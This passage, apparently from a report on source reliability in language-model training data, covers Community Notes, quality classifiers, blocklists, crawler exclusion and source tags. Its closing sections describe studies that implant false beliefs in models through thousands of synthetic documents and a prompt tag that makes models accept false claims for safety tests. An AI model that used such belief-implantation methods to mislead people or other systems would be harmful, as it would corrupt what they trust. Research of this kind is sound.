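The system is slow, though. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) found that 88.5% of 1.8 million notes never got a verdict. Posts that did receive a helpful note got it after 65.7 hours on average, with a median of 15.3 hours. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. The shortage of raters is getting worse. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), users submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first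 half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. A delay of a few days matters more for a new website that imitates a newspaper than for a newspaper that has existed for decades.

A more serious problem is that the system often gives no verdict on the most divisive questions. Around the 2024 US presidential election, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 6.9% of election notes reached helpful status, against 14.7% of all notes in the same period. They found smaller gaps in Britain, France and Germany. Among notes about scams and impersonation, 39% reached helpful status. Both sides dislike scams, but a true correction about an election usually embarrasses one of them. If a developer used such ratings for outlets, the system would be good at rejecting fraudulent shops but would leave many political outlets unrated. The developer should record those outlets as unknown,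 because treating the lack of a verdict as approval would reward any outlet whose supporters defend its falsehoods.

Divisions other than party also matter. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and gave each user and note a position on two scales instead of one. The second scale clearly improved predictions of ratings they had held back, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided users by politics, X had published 71.5% of those that divided users least on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

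Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of the unpublished notes may simply be worse, and that adding a second scale wouldn't get them published under the current rule. The finding also matters for panels balanced by party, because a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still consist almost entirely of people who trust health authorities, or of people who don't. Notes on COVID and vaccines divided users on both scales, and X published only 9.0% of them. Before asking a panel to rate sources on vaccines, a developer should find out how much its members trust health authorities and balance it on that as well.

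## Filtering training text with quality classifiers

NewsGuard has rated about 13,000 websites, but a web crawl can contain tens of billions of documents. Developers therefore sort much of their training text with a quality classifier, which scores each document from its words alone and so can score pages from outlets that no one has rated. But the score only measures how closely a page resembles examples of good text that the developers picked, and they seldom picked them for accuracy.

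### How a quality classifier works

The raw material is usually Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, drew their samples from a version that holds 240 trillion tokens of text from before 2023. The usual procedure, which *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) sets out in general form, has four steps:

1. Developers choose positive examples, which they consider good text, and negative examples, which are usually ordinary pages from the crawl.
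2. They train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. They run it on every document in the crawl, and each one gets a score.
4. They keep the documents above a cutoff, or a fixed share with the highest scores.

The classifier has to be cheap because it processes so much text. A common type, logistic regression, counts the words and short phrases in a document, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results. It then turns the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

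score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training raises the weights of words that are more common in the positive examples and lowers the others. If the weights of a text's words add up to 0, the text scores 0.5, and if they add up to 2.2, it scores 0.9. When the two groups of examples are equally large, a score of 0.9 means that similar text was roughly nine times as common among the positive examples as among the negative ones.

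This procedure doesn't check whether claims are true. Two reports that are identical except that one says 3 people died and the other says 3,000 would get almost the same score. The negative examples, a random sample of the web, include careful local newspapers and expert blogs as well as spam, and training teaches the classifier to mark down the style of all of them.

### Who chose the good examples

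The editorial judgment in a quality classifier lies in the choice of positive examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Reddit's voters therefore helped define quality for GPT-3. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) cite a survey in which 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. They also counted the domains in OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText. The BBC and The Guardian came first, with 1.5% of the documents each. The Daily Mail's website came ninth, with 58,000 documents, although Wikipedia's editors had deprecated the newspaper as a source in 2017.

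Meta relied on Wikipedia's editors instead. For its first LLaMA model, according to *LLaMA* (2023), it trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded those not classified as references. This comes closer to a filter for reliability, because editors choose references under rules about fact-checking. But they also cite a company's website for its founding date, or an unreliable newspaper as evidence of what it printed. The classifier also uses only a page's text, not the outlet's record of accuracy, so a fabricated story passes if it is written like a page that editors would cite.

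*RedPajama* (2024), an open reconstruction of LLaMA's corpus, only approximates Meta's filtering method because Meta gave few details. It took 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the linked pages as positive examples for a classifier, and dropped every crawled document that scored below 0.25. That left about as much text as Meta had used.

By 2024 developers were choosing positive examples for their usefulness in teaching a model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb-Edu, for which a large language model scored sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model learned to imitate the scores, and the usual cutoff is 3. The scores depend on the instructions given to the large model and on whatever that model had learned about education. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports its best results with positive examples in a question-and-answer style. These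 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers mostly written by a chatbot, and ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The filter kept the top 10% of documents.

Some developers used fixed rules instead of quality classifiers. For example, *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, removed paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. Such rules involve less judgment about content, but they can leave false statements in the data.

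The filters of 2025 and 2026 mix these approaches. The positive examples for *MiniCPM4* (2025) include pages that a language model rated highly, the two question-and-answer sets, real educational materials, and textbook-style text that a model wrote. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier for material suitable for schoolchildren, with a cutoff that rises during training from the top 50% of documents to the top 35%. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores documents for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes any that fall short on one or more, which cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. It describes these scores as measures of "surface-level text quality", and an article that passes all four can still be factually wrong.

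### How a small difference in score becomes a large one

OpenAI didn't use a fixed cutoff for GPT-3. For each document, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with a shape of 9 and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 minus the document's score. The aim was to take mostly high-scoring documents and still include some unusual ones. The NumPy function that OpenAI used draws numbers from 0 upwards, and the probability that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−9. Putting in 1 − score for x gives

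probability of keeping a document = (2 − score)^−9

The developers of *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, copied the rule with a shape of 3, which makes it much more lenient.

| Score | Kept with shape 9 (GPT-3) | Kept with shape 3 (The Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Two equally accurate newspapers might each publish 10,000 articles, one in the style of a news agency, with articles that score 0.9, and the other in a chattier style, with articles that score 0.5. GPT-3's rule would keep about 4,240 articles from the first paper and 260 from the second, a ratio of about 16 to 1. If the papers disagreed about something in all their articles, 94% of the remaining articles would contain the first paper's view, and a model that learned to predict this text would learn the imbalance. With a shape parameter of 3, the ratio would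 be only 2.5 to 1.

OpenAI chose a shape of 9 to match the distribution of scores in WebText. The Pile's developers chose 3 because it kept about 24% of their crawl, which was as much text as they needed, whereas 9 would have kept 6%. Accuracy had little to do with either choice. A developer who wanted reliable text would have to check claims in documents with different scores and see whether the error rate falls as the score rises.

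### Whether the scores track accuracy

Gururangan and colleagues ran a test of this kind. OpenAI hadn't released its classifier, so the researchers built a replica from the published description. They trained it on 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a book collection as positive examples, and 240 million words from Common Crawl as negative ones. The replica classified new text correctly 92% of the time.

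They then downloaded 9,900 articles from popular news outlets that Media Bias Fact Check rates high for factual reporting and 7,700 from popular outlets it rates low. The replica's scores for the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from the low-rated outlets got high scores.

The researchers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the cutoff at which the shares of the two groups above it differ most. If all 17,600 articles went into the test, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a largest difference of about 2 percentage points. Wherever a developer set the cutoff, the filter would therefore have kept nearly the same share of articles from reliable and unreliable outlets, so the non-significant result isn't simply due to too little data.

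The ratings describe whole outlets, so some articles in the low-rated group were surely accurate. The test also covered only news. Quality classifiers remove a lot of spam and gibberish, which may well make a corpus more accurate on average. But they seem nearly useless for choosing between news outlets, which is where developers most need help.

The replica did no better with other kinds of quality. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12). The essay question affected its scores far more. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 percentage points higher than essays on the baseline question, regardless of the marks. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

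No one seems to have published a repeat of the news test on the classifiers of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is about style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from the chipmaker Nvidia. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on the 0-to-5 scale. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, about 6% of the documents scored 2 or less in their original form but reached the cutoff of 3 once rewritten.

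The rewriting probably introduced some errors, but it may also have made some pages clearer, so not every increase was a mistake. However, a propagandist can use any chatbot to rewrite a page in the same way and keep its false claims. An honest writer with an informal style may never think of rewriting a page this way.

A classifier could also try to judge accuracy directly. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes one that scores documents for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, among other things. Its developers applied it to 322 million documents and kept only the 16% that scored above the median on all three. Half the documents were above the median for accuracy, so the engagement and structure requirements must have removed about two-thirds of those. Such a filter would probably remove a correct but dry table of measles cases.

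The accuracy score is also a guess from the text. The classifier reads up to 512 tokens at a time and doesn't look anything up, so it can only compare claims with what it has already learned, much as the believer and the doubter judge claims by their expectations. This should work for a page about the flat Earth, but for a disputed claim about immigration, the classifier may just reproduce the opinions of the model that labelled its training examples.

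### Whose pages disappear

A filter that does not measure accuracy still favours some people's writing. To find out whose, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The newspapers have similar purposes, and the researchers could match each one to census data about its area.

Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with length and pronoun use held constant. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

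Papers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a paper in an entirely rural county would score about 7 points lower than one in an entirely urban county. But GPT-3's sampling rule magnifies such differences. It would keep 2.6% of articles scoring 0.50 and 4.0% of those scoring 0.57, so the urban paper would have about 50% more text in the corpus. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between papers, and teenagers wrote the articles, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to professional newspapers.

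Newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher. This is a simple correlation, and those counties are also more urban and better educated, so the classifier may not respond to politics at all. But if conservative outlets are more often small and rural, a filter that gives lower scores to small, rural papers will still disproportionately remove conservative text, even if the papers it removes are just as accurate.

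In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a far wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the owners said about their work and location, and ran ten common filters on a page from each site. One filter was a reconstruction of LLaMA's classifier. Keeping only its top-scoring tenth of pages would keep 32% of pages by news correspondents and 30% of pages by historians. Removing only the lowest-scoring tenth would remove 25% of pages by quilters and 24% of pages by home inspectors. If scores were unrelated to occupation, each of these figures would be about 10%.

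This is a reasonable way to collect news but a poor way to collect information about damp basements, a subject on which a home inspector probably makes fewer mistakes than a correspondent. All five filters that compare pages with Wikipedia, books or popular links gave lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was small. Filters meant only to detect English were also more likely to remove pages from Asia. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because the Asian pages more often included a second language. An accurate English-language newspaper in Taiwan could lose text this way before anyone assessed its quality.

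### The political lean of filtered text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to label about a million English documents from four finished pretraining corpora as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The open model Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 and then Dolmino 3.

| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
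|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Over 93% of each corpus was neutral, and the political text in all four leaned left. The two models found only 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones in a set of news articles labelled by people, so the true imbalance may be larger.

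As a check, the researchers also counted documents from 94 large American news outlets, 74 of which they classed as left-leaning. Those 74 supplied between 80% and 86% of the slanted documents from the whole group. The figure would have been 79% if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, so the check adds little to the main result.

None of this shows that quality filters cause the lean, since the web's political writing may lean left to begin with. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3 and has a slightly lower ratio. The two corpora that Ceron and colleagues call the least curated, RefinedWeb and The Pile, have the highest ratios. This is only weak evidence against the theory that filtering pushes text to the left, because the corpora differ in age and sources, and The Pile's developers had used a classifier on their crawled pages.

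No one seems to have published a comparison of the same crawl before and after a quality filter. A test could start with 200,000 random documents, of which about 10,000 would be political. A filter that keeps a tenth of those would leave about 1,000, enough to detect a change of four or five percentage points in the share that lean left. The labelling would take one graphics processor about two days at the speed Ceron and colleagues report. As with outlet ratings, a change alone wouldn't prove bias, so the developer would also have to compare left-leaning and right-leaning articles of equal accuracy.

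The political lean of a corpus probably affects the model trained on it. Ceron and colleagues compared the positions in each corpus on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with those of the model trained on it, and found an average correlation of 0.88. This doesn't prove that the corpus caused the model's positions, because the study covered only eight issues per model and didn't test the effect of changing the text. Later training may also add to the lean. In the examples of good answers used to train Olmo 3 after pretraining, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one.

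### Blocking whole domains

Developers can also exclude a website by its address, and they usually do this first because it takes little computation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) began with a list of blocked domains and a program that scored the words in each address. For *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, filtering by address cut 5.4 billion entries to 3.4 billion before text extraction.

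Blocklists may exclude domains for reasons other than unreliability. RefinedWeb's developers also blocked common high-quality sources, apparently so that others could combine their corpus with separate collections of them. As with Wikipedia's blacklist, a domain's presence on a blocklist is weak evidence that it is unreliable unless the reason for listing it is known.

A developer who wanted to block misinformation could start with *CRED-1*, in which Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) combine two open lists of unreliable news sites with data from Google's fact-checking and web safety tools. They advise users to treat the ratings as one signal among many. That's sensible, because a blocklist removes everything from a low-rated site. If a fifth of a site's claims are false, blocking it removes four true claims for every false one. Some of the true claims may come from stories that few other outlets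 reported.

Blocklists also miss a lot. If fifty websites carry the same hoax and thirty are on the list, twenty copies remain. Like outlet ratings, blocklists go out of date. Nobody appears to have published error rates for the blocklists that developers use on training text, so we don't know which kind of mistake is more common. A developer could find out with the blind checks of random claims that work for outlet ratings, comparing blocked sites with unblocked ones of a similar size. Any partisan bias in the list passes into the corpus, so left-wing and right-wing sites need separate checks.

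### Publishers that keep crawlers out

These filters can only select from what a crawler has collected, and reliable publishers increasingly refuse to be crawled. A website can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, though the large AI companies' crawlers generally obey.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap has grown quickly since September 2023, when the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

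The most important crawler for open corpora is Common Crawl's. By May 2025, 48% of the reputable sites barred it, against 3% of the misinformation sites. If all the sites were the same size and the crawler obeyed their robots.txt files, a crawl that would have had ten reputable pages for every page of misinformation would have about five, and misinformation's share would rise from 9% to 16%. A quality classifier like GPT-3's couldn't correct this, since it gives both kinds of outlet the same scores.

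The real effect is probably smaller. Older snapshots still contain articles from before the publishers objected, and some developers pay publishers for access. Some websites also block crawlers at the server, even if their robots.txt files allow them. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot, 25% of the reputable sites and 26% of the misinformation sites appeared to block them. The researchers didn't examine any training corpus, so it is unknown how much reliable text models have lost.

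They also relied on Media Bias Fact Check for both groups, and counted as reputable only outlets that it places near the political centre or labels pro-science. A highly accurate magazine with a strong political lean would therefore be in neither group. If left-wing and right-wing publishers bar crawlers at different rates, a corpus could shift politically without its developers intending it. Developers can check for this by comparing the crawler rules of outlets with similar factual ratings on each side. If they find a gap, buying licences from the missing publishers would do more good than adjusting the filter.

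### Whether a model should read unreliable text

Some developers would rather not filter at all. One argument is that a model must be trained on unreliable text to recognise it. If a user repeats the anonymous post's claim about the MMR vaccine, a model trained on many such posts can identify the claim, where it comes from, and what is wrong with it. Fact-checkers quote the claims they refute, so removing every bad source wouldn't remove every false claim. But fact-checkers concentrate on famous claims, so a model trained only on their articles might recognise the MMR claim and still miss a new rumour in the same style.

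Another argument is that filters throw away useful text. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes an experiment with a classifier like GPT-3's at several strengths, and Gururangan and colleagues cite it as evidence that aggressive filtering makes models worse at other tasks. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version, provided they went through it enough times. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped.

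This result has little to do with reliability. Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks, not whether they treated false claims as true or could spot an unreliable source. They also estimate that, for the whole of Common Crawl, training without the filter would work better than filtering only with about 2,000 times the computing power of the largest known training runs.

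Gibberish is also easier for a model to ignore than a plausible lie. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if it reads often enough that the capital is Copenhagen, but they argue that such text is rare. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, and had a language model judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported it and 0.23 refuted it. The ratio of supporting to refuting documents was even higher in astronomy, college biology and world religions.

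Hardly anyone has a motive to lie about these questions on astronomy, such as the moons of Jupiter. The ratio could be far worse for vaccines or elections, so developers should measure it there before relying on the astronomy figures.

The best evidence that bad text can help comes from toxic language. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Li and others, who argue that a model that has seen toxic text in pretraining represents toxicity more clearly, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards. Something similar may be true of misinformation, but it's harder to recognise from the wording than toxicity is, because a false statistic looks just like a true one. The model would need some other clue, such as the name of the source.

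Developers have good reason to delete spam and duplicate copies of hoaxes, because a model learns little from them after the first few examples. Deleting articles from outlets that publish both true and false claims is harder to justify, especially if nobody has checked the outlets' ratings for partisan bias. Keeping a limited sample of these articles, each tagged with its source, would let the model learn what the outlets tend to claim without training it on unattributed text.

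## Marking sources in training text

A developer who keeps a doubtful article in the training data can still tag it with its source. Crawlers record the address of every page they fetch, so adding the tag takes little extra work. Tags may help the model learn which sources to believe, but there is little evidence for this. Most experiments with tags measure how quickly a model learns, and only a few measure which documents it internalises, meaning that it treats their content as true when it later answers questions.

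### Domain tokens and junk biographies

The idea goes back to an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024). In *Physics of Language Models*, they trained small models on computer-generated biographies of invented people and measured how much information about these people each model stored per parameter. They then added junk until it made up seven-eighths of the training text. The junk was also biographies, but of people from a pool of 100 million, so the same person rarely appeared twice.

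Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on useful biographies, with and without junk text mixed in. Training repeated each useful fact 100 times in both cases, but the junk could cut the amount a model stored to a twentieth. When they put one special token at the start of every useful biography, the amount fell only to half. With the token and 300 repetitions, the loss disappeared. They suggested that developers could get a similar benefit by adding the domain name to every web page, because a model can learn without being told which domains are rich in knowledge.

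But the junk biographies were as true as the useful ones. They only appeared less often, so memorising them didn't help the model predict other text. A token that marks text whose facts recur would pick out both a good encyclopedia and fifty websites that repeat the same hoax.

### Putting the domain before each document

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source marking on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, every document began with a line of metadata (information about the document) giving its domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model read this line but was trained to predict only the document itself.

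The researchers left the domains out for the last 10% of training, because users won't supply one with every question. A model that saw domains until the end of training averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests given without them, below the 55.7% of an ordinary model. With the final phase without domains, the average rose to 56.7%.

That model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so including the domains reduced the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues also found gains with two other corpora, and with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

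Putting a web domain in the prompt also changes the finished model's output. With the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, in front of each question, the model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. It answered 54.7% correctly with no domain and 53.6% with the domain of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's domain made the model several times less likely to produce toxic text. Using an invented domain suited to each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%.

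So the model had learned what sort of writing to expect from a trivia site and from 4chan, and it answered accordingly. That knowledge helps only when somebody supplies the domain. These results don't show which sources the model relies on when a user just asks a question. The closest test of that is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The model trained with domains scored 38.5%, the ordinary model 35.2%, and the ordinary model trained on 80 billion extra tokens 37.8%. With only 817 questions, the difference between the first two could easily be chance.

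In one variation, Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random code, and the average stayed at 56.7%. This matters for political neutrality because labels that group articles by source evidently help the model even without the newspaper's name.

### Which labels speed up training

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) got a more modest result in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages that a classifier had scored as educational. They compared marking pages with full web addresses, the educational scores, and labels for topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

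The gain appeared only when five worked examples preceded each test question. With the examples, the ordinary model averaged 46.7% and the one with addresses averaged 47.8%. Without them, the averages were 46.7% and 46.9%. The researchers think the model needs a longer prompt to infer what kind of text it is processing. That is a problem for ordinary use, since many people type a single short question.

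They also failed to reproduce the benefit that Gao and colleagues reported. The same procedure, using domains for the first 90% of training and omitting them for the rest, gave 46.7%, no better than ordinary training. The two teams used different corpora and testing software, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but developers can't count on needing a third less data.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up later that year, found that the quality scores had failed because they were too coarse. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that score at least 3 out of 5, so a rounded score has just three possible values. The team tried finer labels and also placing labels after the text. A label at the end gives the model an extra training task, because the model has to predict it from the preceding text. The table gives average scores on nine tests, with five worked examples.

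| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, three values | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality score to one decimal place | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

Combining the address with the fine quality score gave the model an early lead, which it lost by the end of training. The model trained with the domain alone scored 47.2%, and the one trained with the rest of the address scored 46.9%. The end of an address often summarises the page, so part of the benefit of addresses is unrelated to who published the text. A model trained with five new tokens that carried no information still scored 47.1%. These differences are small, and the tests measure general knowledge and reasoning, so a label that doesn't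 improve the scores could still teach a model which newspapers to believe.

A model can also learn to name its source. *DebugLM* (2026) describes training a model with provenance tags so that it produces one with each answer, and measures how often the tag names the right training dataset. The datasets range from medical conversations to questions about dangerous weapons, so the subject of an answer may be enough to identify its source. It would be much harder to tell which of two newspapers the model learned a fact from if both had printed it.

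### Learning which tag to trust

The experiment closest to learned trust is in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit when ordinary training produces it. The researchers used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias, so the model could learn who an alias stood for only from the experiment's own text.

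In the first stage, one training document defines the alias xyz as standing for Cleopatra. It consists of a tag, the alias and the name, and the tag is a meaningless six-character string such as "qwerty". Separate documents contain questions about xyz with answers, for example that xyz was a queen. The answers fit the definition, so a model that has internalised it can predict them better.

Other definitions carried a different random string and were always wrong. For example, one defined abc as Socrates, but the questions and answers about abc described someone who lived in the United Kingdom. Each of the two strings marked the definitions for 1,000 people. The model trained on five of the six questions about each person, and the researchers kept the sixth as a test.

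In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, for people who hadn't appeared in the first stage. A definition might identify bgn as Darwin, for example. Some definitions had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one, but this time all of them were correct. Afterwards the researchers asked the model questions about the new aliases, such as what bgn did and when bgn was born.

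Across 20 repetitions of the experiment with new tags, aliases and groups of people, the model was better at answering questions about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so it hadn't skipped the unreliable ones. It made less use of them when answering questions, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for doing so.

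The gradients seem to explain part of this effect. A document's gradient is the set of small parameter changes that would make its text easier to predict. After the first stage, the gradient of a new definition with the reliable tag was more similar to the gradients of the matching answers, so learning the definition also made those answers more likely. The researchers don't know exactly what causes this.

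They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values as it answered a question about an alias, but the classifier couldn't identify which tag the alias's definition had carried. The tag had apparently affected how the model learned the definition without leaving an easily readable record of its source. Such a model might give more weight to good sources and still be unable to identify for a user which source it relied on.

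This result is promising, but the researchers call the differences small. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also depended on word order, because the tag made no difference to whether the model could name the person when the name came before the alias, as in "Cleopatra is xyz". Journalists present facts in different orders, so tags may help less with real articles.

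The unreliable source's wrong definitions also influenced the model somewhat, even though their tag had never introduced a correct one. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with wrong definitions than on aliases with no definition.

In another test, the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind each alias. It did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which the researchers couldn't explain. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag and added little trust in the reliable one. When they combined the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unseen one, so the result isn't stable.

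Real outlets aren't always right or always wrong, and the researchers also varied how often each tag was correct. When the reliable tag was correct for 95% of people and the unreliable tag wrong for 95%, the model internalised the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's correct ones, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted those wrong definitions. A model could likewise absorb the occasional errors of a newspaper with an excellent record more than the true stories in a bad tabloid.

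### Documents labelled false

A developer might expect a plain-language warning to work better than a random string. For example, if fact-checkers have refuted the anonymous post about the MMR vaccine, the developer could write "the following is false" above it and train the model on the labeled post.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, by training it on 40,000 invented documents per claim, such as news articles and textbook passages. A model counted as believing a claim if it acted on it. For example, a model trained on the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F could show that it believed this by using 450°F in code for a smart oven.

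The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. This reduced the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a changed law of gravity. It had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, even when the disclaimer listed which parts were false. The model had no trouble understanding the disclaimers, since it readily classified a document as untrustworthy when the researchers showed it one and asked.

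In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using material from Mayne and colleagues, who named the effect Negation Neglect. One false claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The model rejected this claim in 22% of its answers after training on about 10,000 documents that began and ended with strongly worded denials, and also in 22% after training on the same documents without the denials. Across all of Penman's test material, models trained on labelled documents recognised the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

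Penman suggests that the denials fail because they are so short compared with the documents. This fits the way training works, since the claim that Sheeran won helps a model predict the hundreds of words that follow, while the denial helps little. Nothing in the training text penalises the model for repeating the claim later when it answers a question.

Slocum and colleagues found an exception when they trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claims. They think it had learned to play a part without changing its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents only weakened belief, so this method wouldn't solve the problem for newspaper articles.

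Slocum and colleagues also changed how credible the documents looked. Replacing the people and institutions in them with famous or invented ones, or removing them altogether, made no difference. Rewriting technical passages in everyday language lowered belief on some tests. The first result need not contradict the finding that a reliable tag increases belief, because the tens of thousands of new documents all supported the same claim. By Bayes' rule, even if each report multiplied the odds by only 1.01, a thousand independent reports would multiply them by about 21,000. With so much agreement, the apparent quality of the sources hardly matters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a claim that appears in twenty documents from sources that disagree.

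Penman's remedy edits the gradients and leaves the documents unchanged. During training, a small additional network takes the model's internal values and gradients as input and adds a correction to each update. Penman first trains this network so that a model trained with it answers as if its prompt had said the documents were fictional. When the network was then used on new, unlabelled documents, the resulting models recognised the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, and their scores on general tests stayed about the same. Preparing the network took about 190 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. Penman has tried the method only on this one model, training a small set of added parameters.

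Another version taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as a test. When asked about an invented dentist, the model mentioned this origin in 79% of the answers that rejected the claims, and never on unrelated questions. A developer would similarly want a model to remember which outlet made a news claim. But Penman's version also teaches that the claims are false, so applying it to everything an outlet published would teach the model to deny the outlet's true claims too. A version that named the outlet without judging the claim might avoid this, but Penman didn't test one.

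### When agreement stands in for accuracy

During pretraining, a model can compare a source only with other text, not with the facts. In the experiment with aliases, the reliable tag was reliable because its definitions agreed with the questions and answers. On the web, a source gains credibility in the same way by agreeing with other text, including its mistakes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make a bad source seem reliable.

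Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give good evidence that agreement is enough. They wanted a single model that would accept any claim placed in a particular tag, for use in safety tests where a model must believe something untrue. They collected about 10,000 false claims and generated several hundred documents supporting each. During training, every document followed a tag that stated its claim. They also included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

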